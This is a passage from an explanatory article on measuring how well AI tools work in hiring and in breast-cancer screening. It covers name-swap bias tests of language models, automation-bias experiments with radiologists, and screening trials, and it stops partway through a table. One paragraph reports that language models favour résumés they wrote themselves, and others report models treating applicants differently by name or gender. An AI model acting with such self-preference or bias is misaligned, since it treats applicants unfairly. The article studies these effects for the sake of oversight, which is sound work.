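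The revised figures are disputed. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the decision not to correct studies of current employees. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defend the continued use of cognitive tests. But when Sackett and colleagues tried a correction suited to indirect selection, their estimate for cognitive tests rose only from 0.31 to 0.34. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a lower validity of 0.22 for these tests in studies from this century.

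### From a correlation to wrong hires and wrong rejections

*The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) provides tables that convert a correlation into numbers of good and bad hires. Taylor and Russell wanted to counter pessimism about hiring tests. By the usual formula of the time, a test with a validity of 0.50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one. Their tables show that if half of all applicants would do well and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth on such a test, 84% of the hires succeed.

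Let X be an applicant's score, Y the applicant's later performance, and x and y the cut-offs for being hired and for doing well. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the share of hires who do well as

P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y) / P(X ≥ x)

which is the same quantity as the share of flags that are true in breast screening. The calculation assumes that scores and performance together follow a normal distribution.

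Take 1,000 applicants for 200 jobs, and suppose 500 of them would do well. For a validity of 0.40, the published table gives a success rate of 0.73, or 146 good hires out of 200. The other rows come from the same table:

| Validity | Good hires | Wrong hires | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 128 | 72 | 372 |
| 0.40 | 146 | 54 | 354 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 300 |

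Even with a perfectly accurate screening score, the employer would reject 300 good applicants, because there are only 200 jobs. With a validity of 0.40, the employer rejects another 54, one for each wrong hire. The employer may be pleased with 146 good hires instead of 100, but a good applicant still has only a 29% chance of getting a job. The dispute about range restriction also affects the forecast. If a study finds a correlation of 0.25, correcting it to 0.40 adds 18 good hires.

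Taylor and Russell assumed that applicants resemble current employees, so an employer could estimate the share of applicants who would do well from the share of employees who do. But if the employer already screens people, its employees are probably better than its applicants. The employer doesn't know how the people it rejected would have done, which makes it hard both to test the screen and to forecast its benefits.

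### AI scores for interviews and résumés

Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, tested software that scores recorded job interviews. Four of the five authors worked for its maker, HireVue. The software used only the words of the answers, not faces or voices, and HireVue had trained it to reproduce human evaluators' ratings. Across five employers and 1,124 people, its scores had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.24 with job performance. The comparable average for structured interviews scored by people is 0.32. By the table above, a screen with a correlation near 0.24 would yield about 128 good hires out of 200.

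Some applicants took the same kind of assessment twice, and the average correlation between their two scores for a given skill was 0.72. If success means scoring in the top fifth on the second attempt, Taylor and Russell's tables imply that about four in ten applicants who reached the top fifth the first time would miss it the second time. Part of the change in scores comes from applicants giving different answers, and a total across several skills would probably vary less.

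A study from Monash University comes closer to solving the problem of missing outcomes. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. About a year after people applied, the researchers checked their LinkedIn profiles, whether or not the advertised employer had hired them, to see how their careers had developed.

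| Source of the score | Rise in the chance of a new job or role, per standard deviation | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI, from the interview | 7.2 percentage points | 0.14 |
| Recruiters, from the interview | 3.9 points | 0.08 |
| Software, from the résumé | 4.3 points | 0.08 |

The AI was better than the recruiters at predicting who would find a new job, but its scores accounted for only 2% of the variation. When Avery and colleagues put the AI and human scores into one model, the AI's advantage was only weakly significant for new jobs (p < 0.1) and clearer for seniority (p < 0.01). Getting a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. Most Fortune 100 companies use this AI tool, so some of the later employers may have used it to choose people, which would make its predictions look better than they are.

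Few published studies have checked a résumé tool against later events. In one that did, the résumé score weakly predicted finding a job and had no relationship with seniority. There is even less evidence on hiring games. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues did not yet have enough validity studies to compare games and other newer methods with traditional ones. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*, have since tested machine-learning scores of cognitive ability in mock video interviews, with mixed results.

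Studies of recorded interviews also leave out people who refuse to take part. Avery and colleagues found that applicants invited to record answers alone were 45 percentage points less likely to continue than applicants who faced no interview. For a live online interview, the drop was only 17 points. Women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. The AI shortlisted more women than the recruiters did, but it could score only the women who completed the interview.

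### Identical applications with different names

Other experiments give a system two applications that differ only in a detail that should not matter, so they don't need data on outcomes. Researchers first used this method on human recruiters. In one study with more than 83,000 applications, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than identical applicants with other names.

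*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers extended the method to language models. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that three text-matching models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. In a 2025 study, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. The studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so it is hard to say why their results conflict.

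Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same task. Each model screened 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for real entry-level jobs and accepted or rejected each one for a phone interview. The applicants in a pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results could be chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

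Small average gaps can hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, which does not help an applicant who loses an interview because of a name. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant average gap by race or gender.

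Keita and colleagues (November 2026) found that AI models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words but not qualifications. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Gao and colleagues' test had shown the opposite pattern for interviews, where DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points. A company that tested only the interview decision could therefore miss a bias against women in the salary offer.

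The wording of the descriptions explains part of the pay gap. Keita and colleagues had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a further test on 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. A male name, title and pronoun raised the pay estimate in three of four models for the recruiter role, but in only one for the senior role. The descriptions used for men raised it in every case.

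The instructions in these experiments are much simpler than those in a commercial hiring product, which can change the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points in interview rates. An employer has to repeat the test on the product it uses, with its own job ads and settings.

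Choosing applicants by coin toss would pass every name test because it treats all names equally, but it has a validity of zero. Conversely, if software took ten points off every woman's score, the scores could still predict performance fairly well overall, and a validity study that reported one correlation would not reveal the penalty. Avery and colleagues checked whether their AI's scores predicted careers equally well for different groups and found no difference by gender or ethnicity. Even that check would miss a fixed penalty, because subtracting the same number from every woman's score doesn't change the correlation among women.

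### Repeated runs and AI-written résumés

Gao and colleagues set each model to always choose its most likely answer. Without such a setting, a model picks its words partly at random, and Keita and colleagues cite evidence that identical requests can return different outputs. Keita and colleagues also review an earlier study that used 820 versions of a request and found that the acceptance rate changed with the wording. An applicant near the cut-off may therefore pass or fail depending on the run or the wording of the instructions. A buyer can measure this cheaply by running the same applications several times and counting how many decisions change.

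Human recruiters are inconsistent too. Those in Avery and colleagues' study gave systematically different scores at different times of day, and their scores predicted new jobs less well as the day went on. The recruiters also tended to carry their opinion of the first answer over to the rest. Their scores for the first answer had correlations above 0.80 with their scores for each later one, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI.

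*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The preference was stronger in larger models. An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by happening to use the same model as the employer. Name tests can't detect this bias because both résumés in a pair have the same wording. To detect it, a tester has to keep the qualifications the same and change which person or model wrote the text.

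### Random assignment in real recruitment

When researchers assign applicants to an AI or a human process at random, they can compare whole groups without knowing how each rejected person would have done. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision using the interviews and a standardized test. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that went directly to an AI or a human interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

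The results favoured the AI, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that applicants in the AI group received 12% more job offers and started 18% more jobs than those in the human group, and that 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. They suggest that the AI's interviews were more consistent and yielded more information relevant to hiring. However, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, about 7% of which had technical problems, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

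Starts and retention rose by almost the same percentage, so about the same share of new employees must have stayed for 30 days in both groups. The AI interviews therefore helped the firm hire more people who were about as likely to stay. That is a good result, since hiring a larger share of the same applicants would normally lower the average quality of new employees. But because the AI only conducted the interviews, the experiment provides no direct evidence that software can safely reject people on its own.

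*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing the AI's judgement. Of 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs, 1,108 completed an AI interview. The researchers then randomly chose the candidates whose AI reports recruiters would see. The hiring manager who interviewed the shortlisted candidates didn't know which group they came from, so the AI's opinion could not directly influence the manager's. This design can show whether the report improves a recruiter's shortlist, although a recruiter may also follow a biased report. About three-quarters of the applicants dropped out before the AI interview, and the study can't show how they would have done.

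An employer could directly estimate how many good applicants its screen rejects by hiring a random sample of the rejected applicants. In the example with a validity of 0.40, 354 of the 800 rejected applicants, or 44%, would have done well. If the employer hired 50 of the 800 at random, about 22 would succeed, and it could estimate the success rate to within about 14 percentage points. It would also make about 28 bad hires, which few employers would accept. Giving those 50 people a structured interview instead would cost much less, but interviewers also misjudge applicants, so the estimate would be less reliable.

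## Experiments on human review of AI output

In most of the uses described so far, a person makes the final decision and may be relied on to catch errors that the tests missed. Researchers can measure whether people do catch them.

A reviewer can accept wrong advice from the software, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer can also reject correct advice, as when a radiologist dismisses a cancer that the software found. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

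### When a second check multiplies safety

Let a be the share of cancers that the software misses and b the share that the reader misses. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the earlier crack example, where both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% if the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors raises it to 3.7%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, which means the reader catches none of the cracks the AI misses.

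*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which an AI system or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first. Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 cases, with the first reader's marks visible, and made the final decision. Of these double readings, 368 were of breasts with cancer. The first readers missed the cancer in 52 of them and the second readers in 45. Both missed it in 32, whereas independent errors would have produced about six joint misses. The second readers confirmed 303 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had marked, but found only 20 of the 52 that the first reader had missed.

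Some tumours are hard for everyone to see, and a radiologist may also look less carefully where there is no mark. These counts can't separate the two causes.

The formula applies only if either the software or the reader can trigger a call-back. If a reader has to confirm every flag, the misses add up. When the software finds 90% of cancers and the reader confirms 90% of its correct flags, together they find 81%, though with fewer false alarms. A reviewer who sees only what the software selected, such as the recruiter who reads the top 30 of 400 applications, can't correct the software's misses.

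### Accepting wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in breast imaging dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

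| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm somewhat, because it also includes whatever help the right suggestions gave.

False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 brain scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

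In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers when reading alone and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with the AI (0.44 instead of 0.47).

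The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. The AI's scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers would have called back when reading alone. The AI marked three areas on it but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100, and just two readers called the woman back after seeing those scores. However, the AI session always came second, and readers may simply have become less willing to call women back, which would also lead to more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

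AI can still improve radiologists' average performance. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists who read 150 mammograms had a higher AUC with AI support than without it. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the 12 radiologists had a sensitivity of 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without it, but the difference was not significant. Good software is right most of the time, so following it usually helps. Average performance can therefore improve even while radiologists do much worse on the cases the software gets wrong, which are the cases human review is meant to catch.

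The effect of automation bias also depends on how many people read each case. In simulations with Australian screening data, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found that automation bias improved the results of single readers but worsened those of programmes with several readers. A plausible reason is that having several readers helps mainly because they disagree, and they disagree less if they all follow the same software.

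### Rejecting right advice

Warren and colleagues, a team from Google, the NHS and several universities, tested what happens when people have to settle disagreements with an AI. They compared two workflows using the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. One workflow used the decisions of the two original human readers, and the other replaced the second reader with Google's AI. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every proposed call-back.

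The two workflows sent 8,732 cases to arbitration, 3,449 from the human pairs and 5,283 from the pairs with AI. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, decided these cases. They looked at each woman's current and earlier mammograms, then at the original readers' notes and, in the AI cases, the boxes the AI had drawn. They did not see the AI's scores. Only one reader had used AI before, and their training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with known answers.

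| | Two human readers | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers flagged after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers flagged after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

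Overall, the workflow with AI was no worse than two human readers. Its sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.7 to 3.2), well within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Screen readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second.

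With the AI, the pairs flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that the original screening had missed as they did without it, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. The panels dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these, 28 were interval cancers (diagnosed between screening rounds), and 52 were found at the next round.

Some of the dismissals were reasonable. Experts had mapped the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these, the AI had put its boxes in the wrong place, so a panel that examined the marked spot would have found nothing there. In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. In the other 24, it had either drawn false boxes as well as a correct one or located only one of several cancers. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all cases the panels arbitrated with AI. The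 AI doesn't use earlier images, and Warren and colleagues suspect that some panels dismissed its marks because they saw no change since the last screening.

The panels also rightly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, 74% of those they reviewed. If the panels had not been allowed to overrule the AI, the women with the 93 cancers would have been called back, along with about 25 healthy women for each cancer. Even then, follow-up tests might not have found every cancer, especially where the boxes marked the wrong spot.

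In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, radiologists treated an AI's opinion somewhat differently from a colleague's. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mostly because second readers removed its false alarms. They also dismissed 13 of its correct flags. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms than the second readers could remove.

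### Biased recommendations in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment on whether people correct a biased hiring system. Participants recruited online had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Two qualified applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men whose work histories the researchers had matched for quality. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, to catch participants who were not paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two applicants from one racial group and one from the other.

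Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias came from tests of real language models, or reversed their preference. Under severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. After exclusions, including some trials with an error in the recommendations, the analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 choices. For the eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, these are the estimated chances that a participant chose more white than non-white applicants:

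| Recommendations | Chose more white applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 9.3% |

Participants followed the AI's bias in either direction. For the eight low-status jobs, severe bias moved the figure to 84.8% or 13.8%, depending on its direction. Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. Hiring experience did not measurably reduce the AI's influence. When the AI was severely biased against white applicants, even participants who called its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour those applicants for high-status jobs.

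The participants were not professional recruiters choosing future colleagues, and they lost nothing by following the AI's advice because the applicants were equally good. That equality makes the result more troubling. Every applicant the AI recommended was qualified, so each recommendation was defensible on its own. The bias shows only across many decisions, so a reviewer who approves one shortlist at a time cannot see it, and an employer has to count selections by group to find it.

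### Changes that help reviewers

Much advice on using AI tells people to form their own opinion first. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, led an experiment that tested this advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. Sometimes the radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own judgment, and sometimes after. The last row of the table comes from Sossavi and colleagues, who told second readers in half of the cases whether a person or the AI had read first.

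| Change | What the researchers counted | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist judges first | Wrong advice followed | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Heatmap, AI's advice first | Wrong advice followed | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Heatmap, radiologist judges first | Wrong advice followed | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| Second reader knows who read first | Cases in which the reader corrected an error | 13.6% | 19.1% |

Judging first, before seeing the AI's advice, made almost no difference. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because when the radiologists judged first, the researchers counted only correct judgements that the radiologists changed after seeing the advice. But a third is high on either measure. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless calls an initial unaided reading the cheapest available protection. It does at least leave a record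 of what the radiologist thought, so a hospital can find out how often radiologists abandon correct decisions because of the AI.

Heatmaps halved the error, but the session with heatmaps always came last, so practice may explain part of the gain. Heatmaps helped less in a study of 35 neurosurgeons cited in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and only to 88.5% when a heatmap was added. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

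Warren and colleagues suggest displaying the AI's confidence in each box. A low score could help a panel dismiss a false alarm, but it can't draw attention to a tumour that the AI hasn't boxed. Lowering the threshold for showing a box would produce more of them. Readers can dismiss the false ones, but in Taib and colleagues' experiment the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Extra boxes may also make readers distrust the correct one, since women whose cancers the British panels wrongly dismissed had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

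In the hiring experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing applicants. Taking the test first led them to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Testing the person and the software together

A reviewer's miss rate when working alone is a poor guide to how many of the software's misses the reviewer will catch. The aircraft blade experiments described earlier tested people and software separately, so they did not measure how an inspector responds to the software's marks. The earlier illustration assumed that an inspector caught 90% of the cracks the software had missed, so one blade in a million returned to service with a missed crack. If the inspector caught only 39%, as the median British reader did with cancers the AI had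 missed, the figure would be about six in a million. Finding cracks differs from finding tumours, so the true figure for inspectors could be better or worse, but nobody can obtain it by multiplying two separate test results.

Experiments on human review need to measure the share of the software's errors that people catch while using it, which takes many cases. If software misses one cancer in five, researchers need about 500 cancers to get 100 misses, or about 62,500 screens at 8 cancers per 1,000 women. They usually avoid this by using test sets with a much higher share of errors than reviewers would see in practice. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in Taib and colleagues' study, and in 30% of the cases in Pesapane's. Reviewers who see errors that often may become suspicious, while those who see one a week may stop looking for them, so these tests can show that automation bias exists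 but not how common it is in practice.

People also adapt their work to the software in ways that a laboratory test would not reveal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists in the German screening programme read all the examinations the AI had tagged as normal in one run, then switched to other software for the rest. An experiment that presented cases in random order would have tested a different way of working. A joint test therefore has to use the hospital's own worklist, display and arbitration rules as well as its readers and software.

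## Trials and live evaluations in breast screening

A randomised trial in a working screening programme tests the software together with the people and procedures around it, so the result also reflects whether radiologists trust the AI too much or too little. The Swedish MASAI trial was the first such trial of AI for reading mammograms.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). In the AI group, the AI system Transpara (version 1.7) scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The radiologists saw every score, and for scores of 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas. The women didn't know which group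 they were in, but the radiologists did.

This triage accounts for the saving in work. When Larsen and colleagues ran the same version on Norwegian examinations, about one in ten scored 10. At that rate, 100 examinations take 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual saving of 44%.

Gommers and colleagues reported the final results after two years of follow-up. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes below, and the numbers of cancers found at screening follow from the published sensitivities.

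| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether AI support would cause more cancers to be missed at screening and appear later as interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate with standard reading was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. For every 100 interval cancers after standard reading, there could plausibly be as few as 65 or as many as 118 after AI-supported reading.

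The trial's protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the researchers would accept AI support if they could rule out a larger increase. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so the AI passed, though the same data would have failed with a margin of 15%. To prove a reduction, the whole interval would have to lie below 1.00, and it doesn't. If AI support made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

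At the Swedish rate of interval cancers, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. England launched a trial in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). About 3 in 1,000 British women have an interval cancer in the three years between screens. At that rate, if half the women in the English trial get AI-supported reading, the trial should have about an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction once follow-up is complete.

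The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but about two-thirds of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear later. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

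Some of those extra cancers would have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and doctors call detecting these overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed the woman can have the same features. If the AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

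The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive. A simple calculation gives a ratio of 0.73 (95% interval about 0.49 to 1.08), so this difference could also be due to chance.

### An archive test and a live test of the same system

Before a trial, a hospital can run the AI on live cases without letting its output affect any decision, which is called silent deployment. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's researchers and their NHS partners tested the same system in silent deployment and on stored data, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

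The archive test was a good one, covering 115,973 women at five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each service, using mammograms from women outside the test. The AI called back 6.5% of women and caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared later. The first human reader called back 5.5% and caught 43.7%.

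Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the system silently at 12 London sites that belonged to two of the same services. After about two weeks they saw that the AI was flagging too many women and changed the thresholds. These are the call-back rates among the 9,266 women in the analysis:

| | AI, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
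|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

In the first period the AI flagged about 440 of 3,678 women, compared with about 240 if it had flagged them at the archive rate. The 95% interval for the archive rate was narrow, at 6.4% to 6.7%, because it allows only for chance and not for new machines or a different mix of women.

The AI ranked cases equally well in both phases, with a per-breast AUC of 0.98 when the researchers counted cancers the same way. It could still tell suspicious images from normal ones, so the problem was the threshold. But the live phase had only three months of follow-up and 73 cancers, all of which doctors had found through routine screening, so it can't show how well the AI ranked cancers that the human readers missed.

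The researchers blame differences between the 2016 data they used to set the thresholds and the live cases of 2023. Between those years, the services had introduced a newer type of X-ray machine, which also raised call-back rates in the archived cases. The mix of women screened had changed, and human readers had become more selective, especially at service 2. The change in readers can't have raised the AI's own call-back rate, but it widened the gap between the AI and the people it might replace. The study can't separate these causes.

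The researchers wanted the AI's call-back rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. With the new thresholds, service 1 just met that target, but service 2 was still more than five points above.

Silent deployment puts no patient at risk, and here it revealed in two weeks an error that a very large archive had not. It reveals much less about rarer events. The researchers estimate that checking sensitivity in any one group of women, such as an ethnic group, takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which is more than their whole live phase included. Because no reader saw the AI's output, the live phase also couldn't show how readers would respond to it.

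### Using AI after the radiologists have decided

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI evaluation in Grampian, which used version 3 of Mia. An earlier version had flagged almost half of the women there at the maker's threshold. In GEMINI, human readers first made their decision as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they had cleared a woman whom the AI would have called back, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the AI's marks.

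Of 10,889 women, 1,345 had this extra review. The senior readers called back 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised the number found by 10.4%. About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less. In just over half of the cases the readers dismissed, they could see from older mammograms that nothing important had changed.

This design gives fairly clear evidence that the extra step found cancers, because routine reading had already cleared all 11 women. It is less clear how much the AI contributed. The reviewers were experienced and had been told to call women back even for subtle changes. A second look of this kind might find some cancers without AI, and GEMINI had no comparison group to test that. Eleven cases is also a small number, compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about 5% to 19%, allowing for chance alone.

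De Vries and colleagues also estimate, from a simulation, that AI could reduce the number of readings by up to 31%. In the simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman was healthy. The saving is 31% if one person does each extra review, 25% if two do and 19% if three do. De Vries and colleagues assume that the first reader would work just as carefully without a human colleague reading the same images.

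The AI assessed fewer than two-thirds of the 17,421 women who attended. The images of 4,992 women never reached it because an IT session timed out after 30 minutes without activity. Another 1,260 examinations fell outside the software's intended use. This did not affect the women's care, because two people read every mammogram. If the AI had replaced the second reader, the same fault would have left almost 5,000 women with one reader unless staff noticed and stepped in.

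The hospital also kept conditions unusually steady by pausing all changes to its X-ray machines during the study, because earlier work had shown that such changes could affect the AI. Even so, the AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier archive test. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the thresholds first, but the study team lacked the time and approvals to do so. Three-year follow-up is not yet available, so the number of cancers that both the readers and the AI missed is still unknown.

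### When radiologists choose which cases the AI helps with

Germany's PRAIM study is far larger than MASAI but has a weaker design because women were not randomly assigned. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI-supported viewer for each examination, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it.

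Some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, so the AI group got more of the easy cases. In that group, 59.4% of examinations had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers had not foreseen this problem, which they describe as "severe selection bias", and had to change their analysis plan.

They addressed this with overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability e that it would be in the AI group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists who read the examination. Each examination in the AI group then gets a weight of 1 − e, and each one in the control group gets a weight of e. Suppose two radiologists use the AI for 90 of every 100 examinations with a normal tag. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9.

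| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
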